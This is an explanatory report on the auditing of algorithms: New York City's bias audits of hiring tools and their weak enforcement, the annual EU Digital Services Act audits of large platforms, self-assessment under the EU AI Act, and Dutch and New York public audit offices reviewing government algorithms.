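Wright and colleagues made the first systematic search for these audits in October and November 2023. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to act like job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates or ran well-known internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

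| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice, but the figures don't show how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might use one and have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing published and cannot tell whether there is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

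Another possibility is that the employer commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. There is some reason to suspect this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

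An employer could rationally choose not to publish its audit results. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. Federal agencies now give disparate impact low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. A law that requires employers to publish bad results but doesn't forbid them gives those with the worst results the most reason not to publish.

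### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and compared their list with those of other researchers. This took hundreds of hours. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies.

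The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some suppliers that posted audits of their own products. The researchers could find audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry survey had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track job applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not measure violations. Missing repeat audits are somewhat better evidence of violations, because the law requires a new audit every year for as long as an employer uses the tool. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

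In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could be, using the same method as in the example of the 40 applicants. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28 per cent of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

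Even as published, 53 per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios, so the two are not directly comparable. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial categories and every combination of them can report 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. Small groups will produce some low ratios by chance. The later study also covered many more audits. All of its low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex, and in 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate.

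Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but a reader often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Employers set their own cutoffs, so pooled data can hide an employer's own results. For example, a company with 100 male and 100 female applicants might use a strict cutoff that selects 40 men and 20 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. If it pools its records with those of larger companies, whose tools selected 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,800 of 10,000 women, it can post a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from one supplier, HireVue. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue would still learn little about JetBlue's own results.

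Another 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in the rest the researchers could not identify the type of data. One audit generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough of them every group's ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real applicants. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

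Some auditors and suppliers drew confident conclusions anyway. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The researchers recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all audits in one place and in a standard format. A regulator with few engineers could do this with a web page and a template. The researchers also propose giving auditors deeper access to the tools, which would require more technical work from everyone.

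### The State Comptroller's audit of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account. (The Comptroller's audits of AI used by government agencies are a separate matter.)

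The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general enquiry line, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. According to the blog post, staff made 12 calls, and three reached the right place. With so few calls the true failure rate is uncertain, but the system was clearly not working. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

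Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants are unlikely to know that an employer used one if it posted no audit and sent them no notice.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had taken the companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something, and the department could not have found an employer that ignored the law completely.

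Many of these problems were failures of ordinary administration and cannot be blamed on a lack of engineers. Routing a phone call, logging a complaint and noting when a company's next audit is due require no engineering skill. The department also had a formal enforcement workbook, but its reviewers did not use it. A careful reader can also spot many faults in the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86 per cent of the audits they studied, although the law requires employers to publish it. They also found selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, which an official could check with a calculator.

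Other faults take a specialist to detect. A generalist may see a table of ratios near 1 and not realise that the scores behind it were random. It also takes some technical knowledge to decide whether software uses machine learning in the sense the law intends, or whether a pooled sample provides any evidence about one employer. The department had arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but DLA Piper reports that the department did not consult that office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The failure was therefore partly procedural. Reviewers without technical training may not recognise the cases that require an expert, so they need a rule for when to call one.

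### The department's reply and changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The point about resources is fair, but the one about evidence is weaker because DCWP received almost no complaints and reviewed only companies with published audits, so it had little chance of finding widespread non-compliance.

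Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some of them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits under this law and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement.

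The department's refusal to look for violations is the most damaging of these, since an employer that publishes nothing is unlikely to attract attention. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

The department has since gained a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission before becoming commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also expanded the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department contacts them. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,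 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which gives it in-house expertise it lacked. So far the division is better known for its work on wages. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that it helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers and will support the enforcement of wage laws. Its analysts could presumably recalculate an impact ratio from an employer's records, but having them does not mean that anyone is now checking bias audits. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still said that enforcement would tighten if the department carried out the recommendations.

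The city has not changed Local Law 144 to deal with these problems. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change private employers' duties.

The law may have had some effect even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaced the tools. If recruiters now read the résumés, they may be more biased than the software was, and no one has to publish their impact ratios.

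Other states have adopted different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires written notices instead of bias audits. It also lets courts consider an employer's testing for bias in discrimination cases. That gives Connecticut employers a reason to test seriously and keep the results, whereas a New York City employer with a low impact ratio may be safer legally if it never publishes it.

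## Annual audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. As with New York City's bias audits, the company chooses its own auditor, but the EU auditor must state whether the company complied.

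The audit covers nearly all of a service's duties under the Act (Article 37). Several of these duties concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and rank what each user sees. A platform must explain in plain language what mainly determines its recommendations (Article 27), and the largest services must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38). They must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children or elections (Article 34), and take effective measures to reduce them (Article 35).

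### Who may audit, and what they can see

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. An auditor needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical competence to examine the service. Firms can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm may bring in specialists in algorithms, but each firm must be independent of the platform. The platform itself checks that the auditor qualifies, and no regulator approves the choice.

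Zornetta summarises the independence rules in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026). An auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, its fee must not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor that can keep a client for ten years may still have a reason to please it. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts may also do this audit.

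On paper, the platform must explain its algorithms and give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It must also hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. One critic quoted by Zornetta said this gives companies an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". Large audit firms also objected, because criteria that vary between audits make the results hard to compare. But some auditors have published the platforms' benchmarks, so outsiders can at least see and criticise weak ones. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first reports.

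### What reasonable assurance means

The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. An accountant who gives reasonable assurance states that the accounts contain no material error, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decisions. An accountant who gives limited assurance does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material error.

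Accountants often describe the chance of wrongly approving something with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious problem arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The delegated regulation requires auditors to consider all three for every duty but does not prescribe the formula.

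Suppose an auditor is checking whether a platform tells users why it removed their posts, and wants an audit risk of no more than 5 per cent. The auditor cautiously sets inherent risk at 100 per cent and judges that the platform's own checks would miss a serious problem half the time. Detection risk can then be at most 10 per cent. If failing to give reasons for 2 per cent of removals would be material, the auditor needs a random sample of 114 removals with no failures, because 0.98 to the power of 114 is just under 0.10. An auditor who does not rely on the platform's checks at all needs a sample of 149 with no failures.

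The first two numbers are judgements, so the result is less exact than it looks. The method still works reasonably well here because anyone can recognise a missing message, count removals and agree on a threshold. In the first round of audits, for example, Zalando's auditors could draw a firm conclusion from outcome evidence because they applied the online retailer's own counting methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published.

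The auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has a month to respond in an audit implementation report. It must either adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so and propose other measures.

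### FTI's audit of X

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the consulting firm FTI's 2024 audit of the social network X as unusually critical. One of the audit's criteria came from Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires a service to assess how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each systemic risk.

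FTI checked whether X had made these assessments and found basic gaps, including in X's analysis of its recommender systems. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to provide it. FTI also objected to how X had assessed its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how widely it spreads them. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to also consider that leaving the posts up might increase risk.

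FTI reached negative conclusions on risk assessment and risk reduction. The findings that Albert describes rest on process evidence, meaning what X had analysed and could document. This was enough to establish a breach, since the law requires the analysis, but it did not show how the recommender had affected users. To get outcome evidence, FTI could have compared how many people saw a sample of restricted posts with how many saw similar unrestricted ones. The delegated regulation encourages experiments on algorithms but requires them only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.

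X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. X then hired another auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating. The rules permit a change of auditor, and regular changes can protect independence, but X replaced a critical auditor after one year.

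The duty to offer recommendations without profiling is easier to test from outside the platform. An auditor could create some accounts that watch only football videos and others that watch only cookery videos, turn off profiling on all of them, and compare the first 50 recommendations each receives. If two football accounts share 45 recommendations but a football account and a cookery account share only 20, the system is probably still using their viewing histories. If both pairs share about 45, it probably isn't.

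Such a test would not show whether users can find the switch. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, argued in a March complaint about YouTube that Google denies users a "directly and easily accessible alternative" to profiling. In the second round of audits, published a few months earlier, auditors had reported no negative conclusions on any recommender system. EDRi's complaint is an allegation, but an auditor could check it by watching 20 ordinary users look for the setting.

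### Results so far

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has a stake in the subject because it audits some of these platforms.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
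|---|---|---|
| Services in KPMG's comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Another overall opinion, or none | 3 | 4 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services passed on most duties but still failed overall, because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a service had 70 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion. Real failures cluster, but a reader still learns little from the overall opinion, because a late notification and a neglected danger to children have the same effect on it.

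The counts of negative findings are uncertain. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative overall opinions in the first round. Zornetta's table for that round lists 39 findings of non-compliance among about 1,300 conclusions, or 3 per cent, compared with KPMG's 11 per cent. The auditors used different labels, which the two studies may have sorted differently.

Some results are odd. In the first round, Wikipedia's auditor found that it complied with all 77 duties that applied to it. In the second, the same auditor gave it the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. X's new auditor reached no negative conclusions on individual duties but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The delegated regulation bases a negative overall opinion on at least one negative conclusion, so it is hard to see how this result follows from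 the rules. Facebook and Instagram were in much the same position but received no overall opinion.

In Zornetta's table, auditors declined to reach a conclusion 110 times in the first round. In 53 of these cases, at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, they declined because of an ongoing Commission investigation. In the other 57, the evidence was inconclusive, and 30 of those cases were at Booking.com. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its transparency reports, and its auditors could not find another way to check the figures.

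An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach conclusions on duties under investigation, saying the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. This advice has some merit, and the Commission probably loses little, since it is already gathering its own evidence. But an investigation can last for years, during which the public gets no independent conclusion on the matters that worried the regulator most. Albert also suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

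The companies are still publishing the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, which shows that an auditor can judge the substance of a platform's decision as well as its paperwork.

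In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A new service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish, so the first audit reports for these three services should be ready by about the end of 2027.

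### Assurance about systemic risk

Auditors find it much harder to give reasonable assurance that a platform has reduced systemic risk than that it has sent users the reasons for its moderation decisions. Suppose a video platform reports that it has halved the share of self-harm videos in teenagers' feeds, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. An auditor can check both figures by sampling feeds, if reviewers agree on what counts as a self-harm video. The auditor can also check when the platform changed the algorithm and whether the change was working throughout the year.

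If 0.1 per cent of videos concern self-harm, a teenager who watches 200 videos a day would see one every five days on average, and the Act does not state whether that is acceptable. The average may also hide a worse problem. If 1 per cent of teenagers get feeds in which 10 per cent of videos concern self-harm, and the rest see none, the overall share is still 0.1 per cent, but the teenagers in that small group see 20 such videos a day. The delegated regulation partly addresses this by requiring auditors to consider personalisation and vulnerable groups when they choose samples. Even a perfect sample would not show how much harm the videos caused.

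Auditors have mostly checked procedure. Albert found that first-round auditors looked at whether platforms had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a remedy. Three audits recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. The second-round figures in KPMG's study show how much the wording of a duty matters. Conclusions were positive in 87 per cent of cases on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, but in only 30 per cent on the duty to reduce the risks. Another 43 per cent of conclusions on risk reduction came with comments, 9 per cent were negative, and in the rest the auditor could not conclude.

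Financial auditors also make difficult judgements, such as whether a company will survive another year, but they have decades of standards and past cases to guide them. Zornetta notes few precedents for giving reasonable assurance about anything as qualitative as these duties. Some commenters on the draft rules wanted limited assurance instead. Limited assurance would better reflect the current evidence, but it would also make a clean opinion easier to get.

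A better remedy is for the regulator to supply criteria. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure their child protection against those guidelines. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a platform follows a specific guideline, but the Commission should judge whether following it makes children safe enough.

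### The Commission's own investigations

The Commission treats the audits as one source of information among several. According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), the Commission and national regulators also read the companies' risk assessments and audits to identify recurring risks across the EU. Audit reports can help officials decide what to ask, but the Commission bases any fine on its own findings. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information by January 2026, and these had led to 15 investigations.

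The Commission gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it opened in Seville in 2023 within its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. The centre's data scientists and other researchers help enforcement teams analyse platforms' documents, test algorithms and carry out inspections. They can use evidence that outside researchers rarely get, because the Commission can order a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them.

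A shared centre makes sense for platforms that run much the same system in all 27 member states. Each country would otherwise need its own specialists to study the same TikTok feed. But there are more than 20 services, each with many algorithms that change often, so the centre has to be selective. A good audit could help it choose what to examine, for instance by showing that a platform had never tested its recommender on children's accounts.

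Recommender systems are now a subject of enforcement. The European Commission (2026) listed a preliminary finding against TikTok under the Act in its November news. Its concerns about TikTok include the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed shows users more and more of what they have already watched. The Commission could not have learned of this from the first-round audit, because TikTok's auditor gave no conclusion on systemic risk.

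### Where the auditor and the Commission disagreed

The Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. In 2024 FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X complied. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included this one. It objected that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

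A company can process applications in an orderly way and still keep researchers out. FTI could have checked for this by sampling applications and asking the researchers whether they got the data, how long it took and what it cost. This would not have required any knowledge of X's algorithms. General leniency doesn't explain the mistake either, since FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk.

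In the first round of audits, KPMG issued no negative conclusions about AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, and declined to reach a conclusion on systemic risk because the Commission was investigating. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the Act so far, for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

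One fairly simple fault was that AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal listings because it relied on a single measure that captured only part of its moderation, according to Ernicke in *Digital Services Act*. Suppose a marketplace counts 10,000 illegal listings that its software removed but omits another 15,000 that staff removed after complaints. An auditor who asked for every record of removals would find that the true total was at least 25,000. Accountants routinely make this kind of check when they compare a company's reported sales with its bank deposits.

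### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a separate law, relies much less on outside auditors. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the company that provides the system checks it against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and keeps a technical file. National authorities can demand the file later and, under stricter conditions, the source code. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. The Act requires member states to give these authorities enough staff with expertise in AI and to report on their resources every two years, though France's CNIL is already short of resources. If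 an authority has no one to read the technical files, a provider's mistaken assessment of its credit model may go unnoticed until refused applicants complain.

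## Public audit offices that inspect government algorithms

Tax offices, police forces and benefit agencies use automated decision systems too, and public audit offices can usually inspect these systems. Audit offices mainly check whether government bodies spend public money lawfully and well, so most of their staff are not engineers. Audit offices have a stronger legal position than a platform's private auditor, because the audited body does not choose or pay them and generally has to hand over what they request. Dutch ministries supplied all the information auditors wanted for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), a first survey of algorithms in central government. But audit offices generally cannot fine an agency or order it to switch off a system. They report to parliament and depend on ministers to act.

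### The Dutch assessment framework

The Dutch government had no common list of requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one as part of its 2021 survey. The Court's *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", 2022) applied these requirements to nine algorithms.

Auditors begin with seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data, whether it learns from data and whether it acts without human involvement. The answers determine which detailed questions apply. There are eight on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy and a long list on IT management. Ethics is a fifth heading but has no questions of its own. The Court links ethical principles, such as fairness and human autonomy, to questions under the other four headings.

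Each question addresses a particular risk. For example, former employees might still be able to alter an algorithm, so auditors ask whether the organisation changes access rights when people leave or move jobs. A generalist can compare a list of leavers with a list of active accounts. Auditors also ask whether the model's inputs contain the thing it is supposed to predict, like the collections calls in the personal loan example, which takes a specialist to answer.

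The Court chose the nine algorithms from its 2021 survey, press reports and other lists. It looked for ones that greatly affect people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to misuse, and it wanted a mix of technologies and policy areas. Because it selected algorithms for their risk, it warned against drawing conclusions about government as a whole.

It also considered only algorithms in current use. This excluded the most notorious candidate, a model that the tax authority had used until July 2020 to select benefit applications for manual checks. The data protection authority found the model's use of applicants' nationality discriminatory. Auditors applying the framework would probably have found that fault, since nationality would have appeared on a list of the model's inputs.

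For each risk, auditors asked the organisation to explain how it had limited the risk and to provide documents as proof. They also interviewed staff and looked at the models, and could generally explain in outline how the models worked. At least two auditors scored each algorithm, and the organisation could respond to the draft scores with more evidence.

The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. For example, if an agency could not show who was able to edit the code that calculates benefits, the risk would be high, but the auditors might lower it if a second person had to approve every change. An algorithm failed if even one important element had a high remaining risk.

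### Three passes and six failures

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met the requirements? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Yes | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flags welfare payments for municipalities to check | Yes | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of applications for pandemic business support | No | IT controls |
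| Benefits department | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for state pensions | No | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No bias check or privacy assessment; IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Agreements with its supplier; IT controls |
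| National Office for Identity Data | Helps judge the quality of passport photos | No | Agreements with its supplier; no bias check or privacy assessment; IT controls |

None of the six organisations that failed could show that only the right staff had access to the data or could change the algorithm. The Court had reported weak IT management in government for years, so the problem was neither new nor specific to algorithms, but the stakes can be large. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the system containing the housing benefit rules calculates €15.8 billion a year in various benefits for 5.7 million households.

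The most basic problem was at the identity office, which had outsourced its photo-checking software without clear agreements about how it should work and did not know which features of a photo it assessed. The office therefore could not tell whether the software rejected some groups' photos more often. A black-box test would have helped. For example, if officials submitted 500 acceptable photos from each of two groups and the software rejected 15 from one and 40 from the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The Court's method relied on documents and interviews and did not include tests like this.

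The police predict crime from past records, which partly reflect where officers used to patrol. The auditors found that nobody had checked whether this biased the predictions, but they could not establish whether it did. They reached the same limit with most of the other algorithms, and wrote that they could not rule out bias in some of them.

Similarly, passing the audit does not prove that the driver testing office correctly judges who is fit to drive, and the failures did not show that anyone had received the wrong pension. The Enterprise Agency had used past experience to improve its risk model, but had not analysed the differences between what businesses requested and what they received. It therefore remained unclear whether the agency had approved and refused the right applications.

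All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, while both complex ones, the police's and the identity office's, failed. This is weak evidence that complex algorithms are more likely to fail, because if complexity made no difference, three passes chosen at random from the nine would all be simple 42 per cent of the time.

### What the agencies did next

The state secretary for digitisation took the findings seriously and had the ministries' own information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs. The officers decided that they could. This process was quick, but the officers worked for the organisations that had just failed the audit.

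Several agencies disputed the findings, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying. The police had some grounds to complain, because the framework's privacy questions are based on the EU's general data protection law, while a separate Dutch law governs most police data. In June 2022 the justice minister told the Dutch House of Representatives that the police were acting on the recommendations, but also qualified some of the findings.

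The Netherlands Court of Audit returned to the subject in October 2024 with *Focus on AI in central government*, which counted AI systems across central government. The Court found that organisations did not know if performance met expectations for 35 per cent of the systems they were using, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. An auditor needs no technical training to ask what a system was meant to achieve. The organisations also classed most of their own systems as minimal risk, and these ratings deserve the same caution as insurers' ratings of their own models.

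### A joint guide for auditing machine learning

The Dutch auditors also worked with the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and Britain on a guide to auditing machine learning, published in November 2020. It includes a catalogue of audit questions and a spreadsheet to help auditors work through them. According to the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) in its announcement, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the guide draws on ordinary software audits, pilot projects and research. The offices relied on these sources because few agencies had used machine learning for long.

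The guide distinguishes a model's developers from its "product owner", who is responsible for the model's part in the agency's decisions. The British National Audit Office's article *How to audit artificial intelligence models* notes that owners and developers are almost always different people, and that owners may not tell developers what they need. A benefits manager might care most about sparing honest claimants an investigation, while the developer tries to catch as much fraud as possible. Auditors can discover such mismatches by interviewing the two separately, as bank examiners do.

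*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary by Beckstrom, the Norwegian audit office's chief data scientist, describes the records an agency should have. They include well-organised code with comments, details of the hardware and software, the reasons for choosing the algorithm and a plan for maintaining it. If consultants built the model, the auditor should find out who will maintain it after they leave. The auditor should also check that the developers did not test the model on its training data, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

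Beckstrom writes that an audit does "not necessarily" require highly specialised knowledge, provided the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. The British office has a stricter standard and expects auditors to understand common programming languages and the basics of cloud services. Few generalists could meet that standard, so a team of generalists and a data scientist seems sensible, much as in bank examinations.

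The data scientist can re-run the development process to see whether the documented code and data produce the model the agency uses. If they do not, the records are incomplete or someone has changed the code, the data or the model. Beckstrom also suggests training other models for comparison, which is particularly useful when the agency's model is hard to explain. If a complex model found 120 cases of fraud among the 1,000 people it ranked highest, and a simple points system found 115, the agency would have to justify giving up an explainable system for five extra cases.

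Either exercise may miss bias in the data. A rebuilt model learns from the same records as the original, so it may reproduce the same mistakes. The auditor also has to ask how the agency collected those records.

Brazil's audit office has since joined the group, which has produced a newer catalogue. According to the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, it also covers changes made after launch and the monitoring of live systems.

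### New York's missing inventories

The New York State Comptroller, whose staff also examined how New York City enforces its hiring law, has found serious gaps in government oversight of AI, mostly by asking for records. A 2023 audit covered the city's police, education, buildings and child services agencies. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that city agencies had declared 23 algorithmic tools in 2020, but the city's public list contained 16. The education department had not declared software that wrote personalised lesson plans. The buildings department did not know what AI its approved façade inspectors used and did not think it was responsible for finding out.

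The police said a federal standards institute had evaluated their facial recognition software. The auditors found no evidence that the police had read the evaluation or decided what accuracy would be acceptable. According to VICE, they also found that officers had kept getting access to another tool, Clearview AI, for six months after what the police called a 90-day trial. The child services agency said it routinely tested a model that prioritises cases for review, but could not produce logs of its bias tests. It also said the model was fairer than experienced caseworkers, which may well be true, but outsiders have little reason to believe it without the logs.

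In April 2025 the Comptroller published a similar audit of four state agencies. The state had no inventory of its AI, and its eight-page policy had only two sentences on managing bias, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the policy, although the state's technology office disagreed. The department disputed parts of the audit and said it did test its document-checking system.

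The prison service was using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls with no plan for measuring its error rate. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the auditors could not verify the supplier's claim to have reduced bias. Even without the supplier's help, they could have estimated the share of false alarms by having staff listen to a sample of flagged calls. If 150 out of 200 were harmless, for example, about three-quarters of the system's flags would be false alarms. Estimating how many dangerous calls the system missed would take far more listening, because most unflagged calls are presumably innocent.

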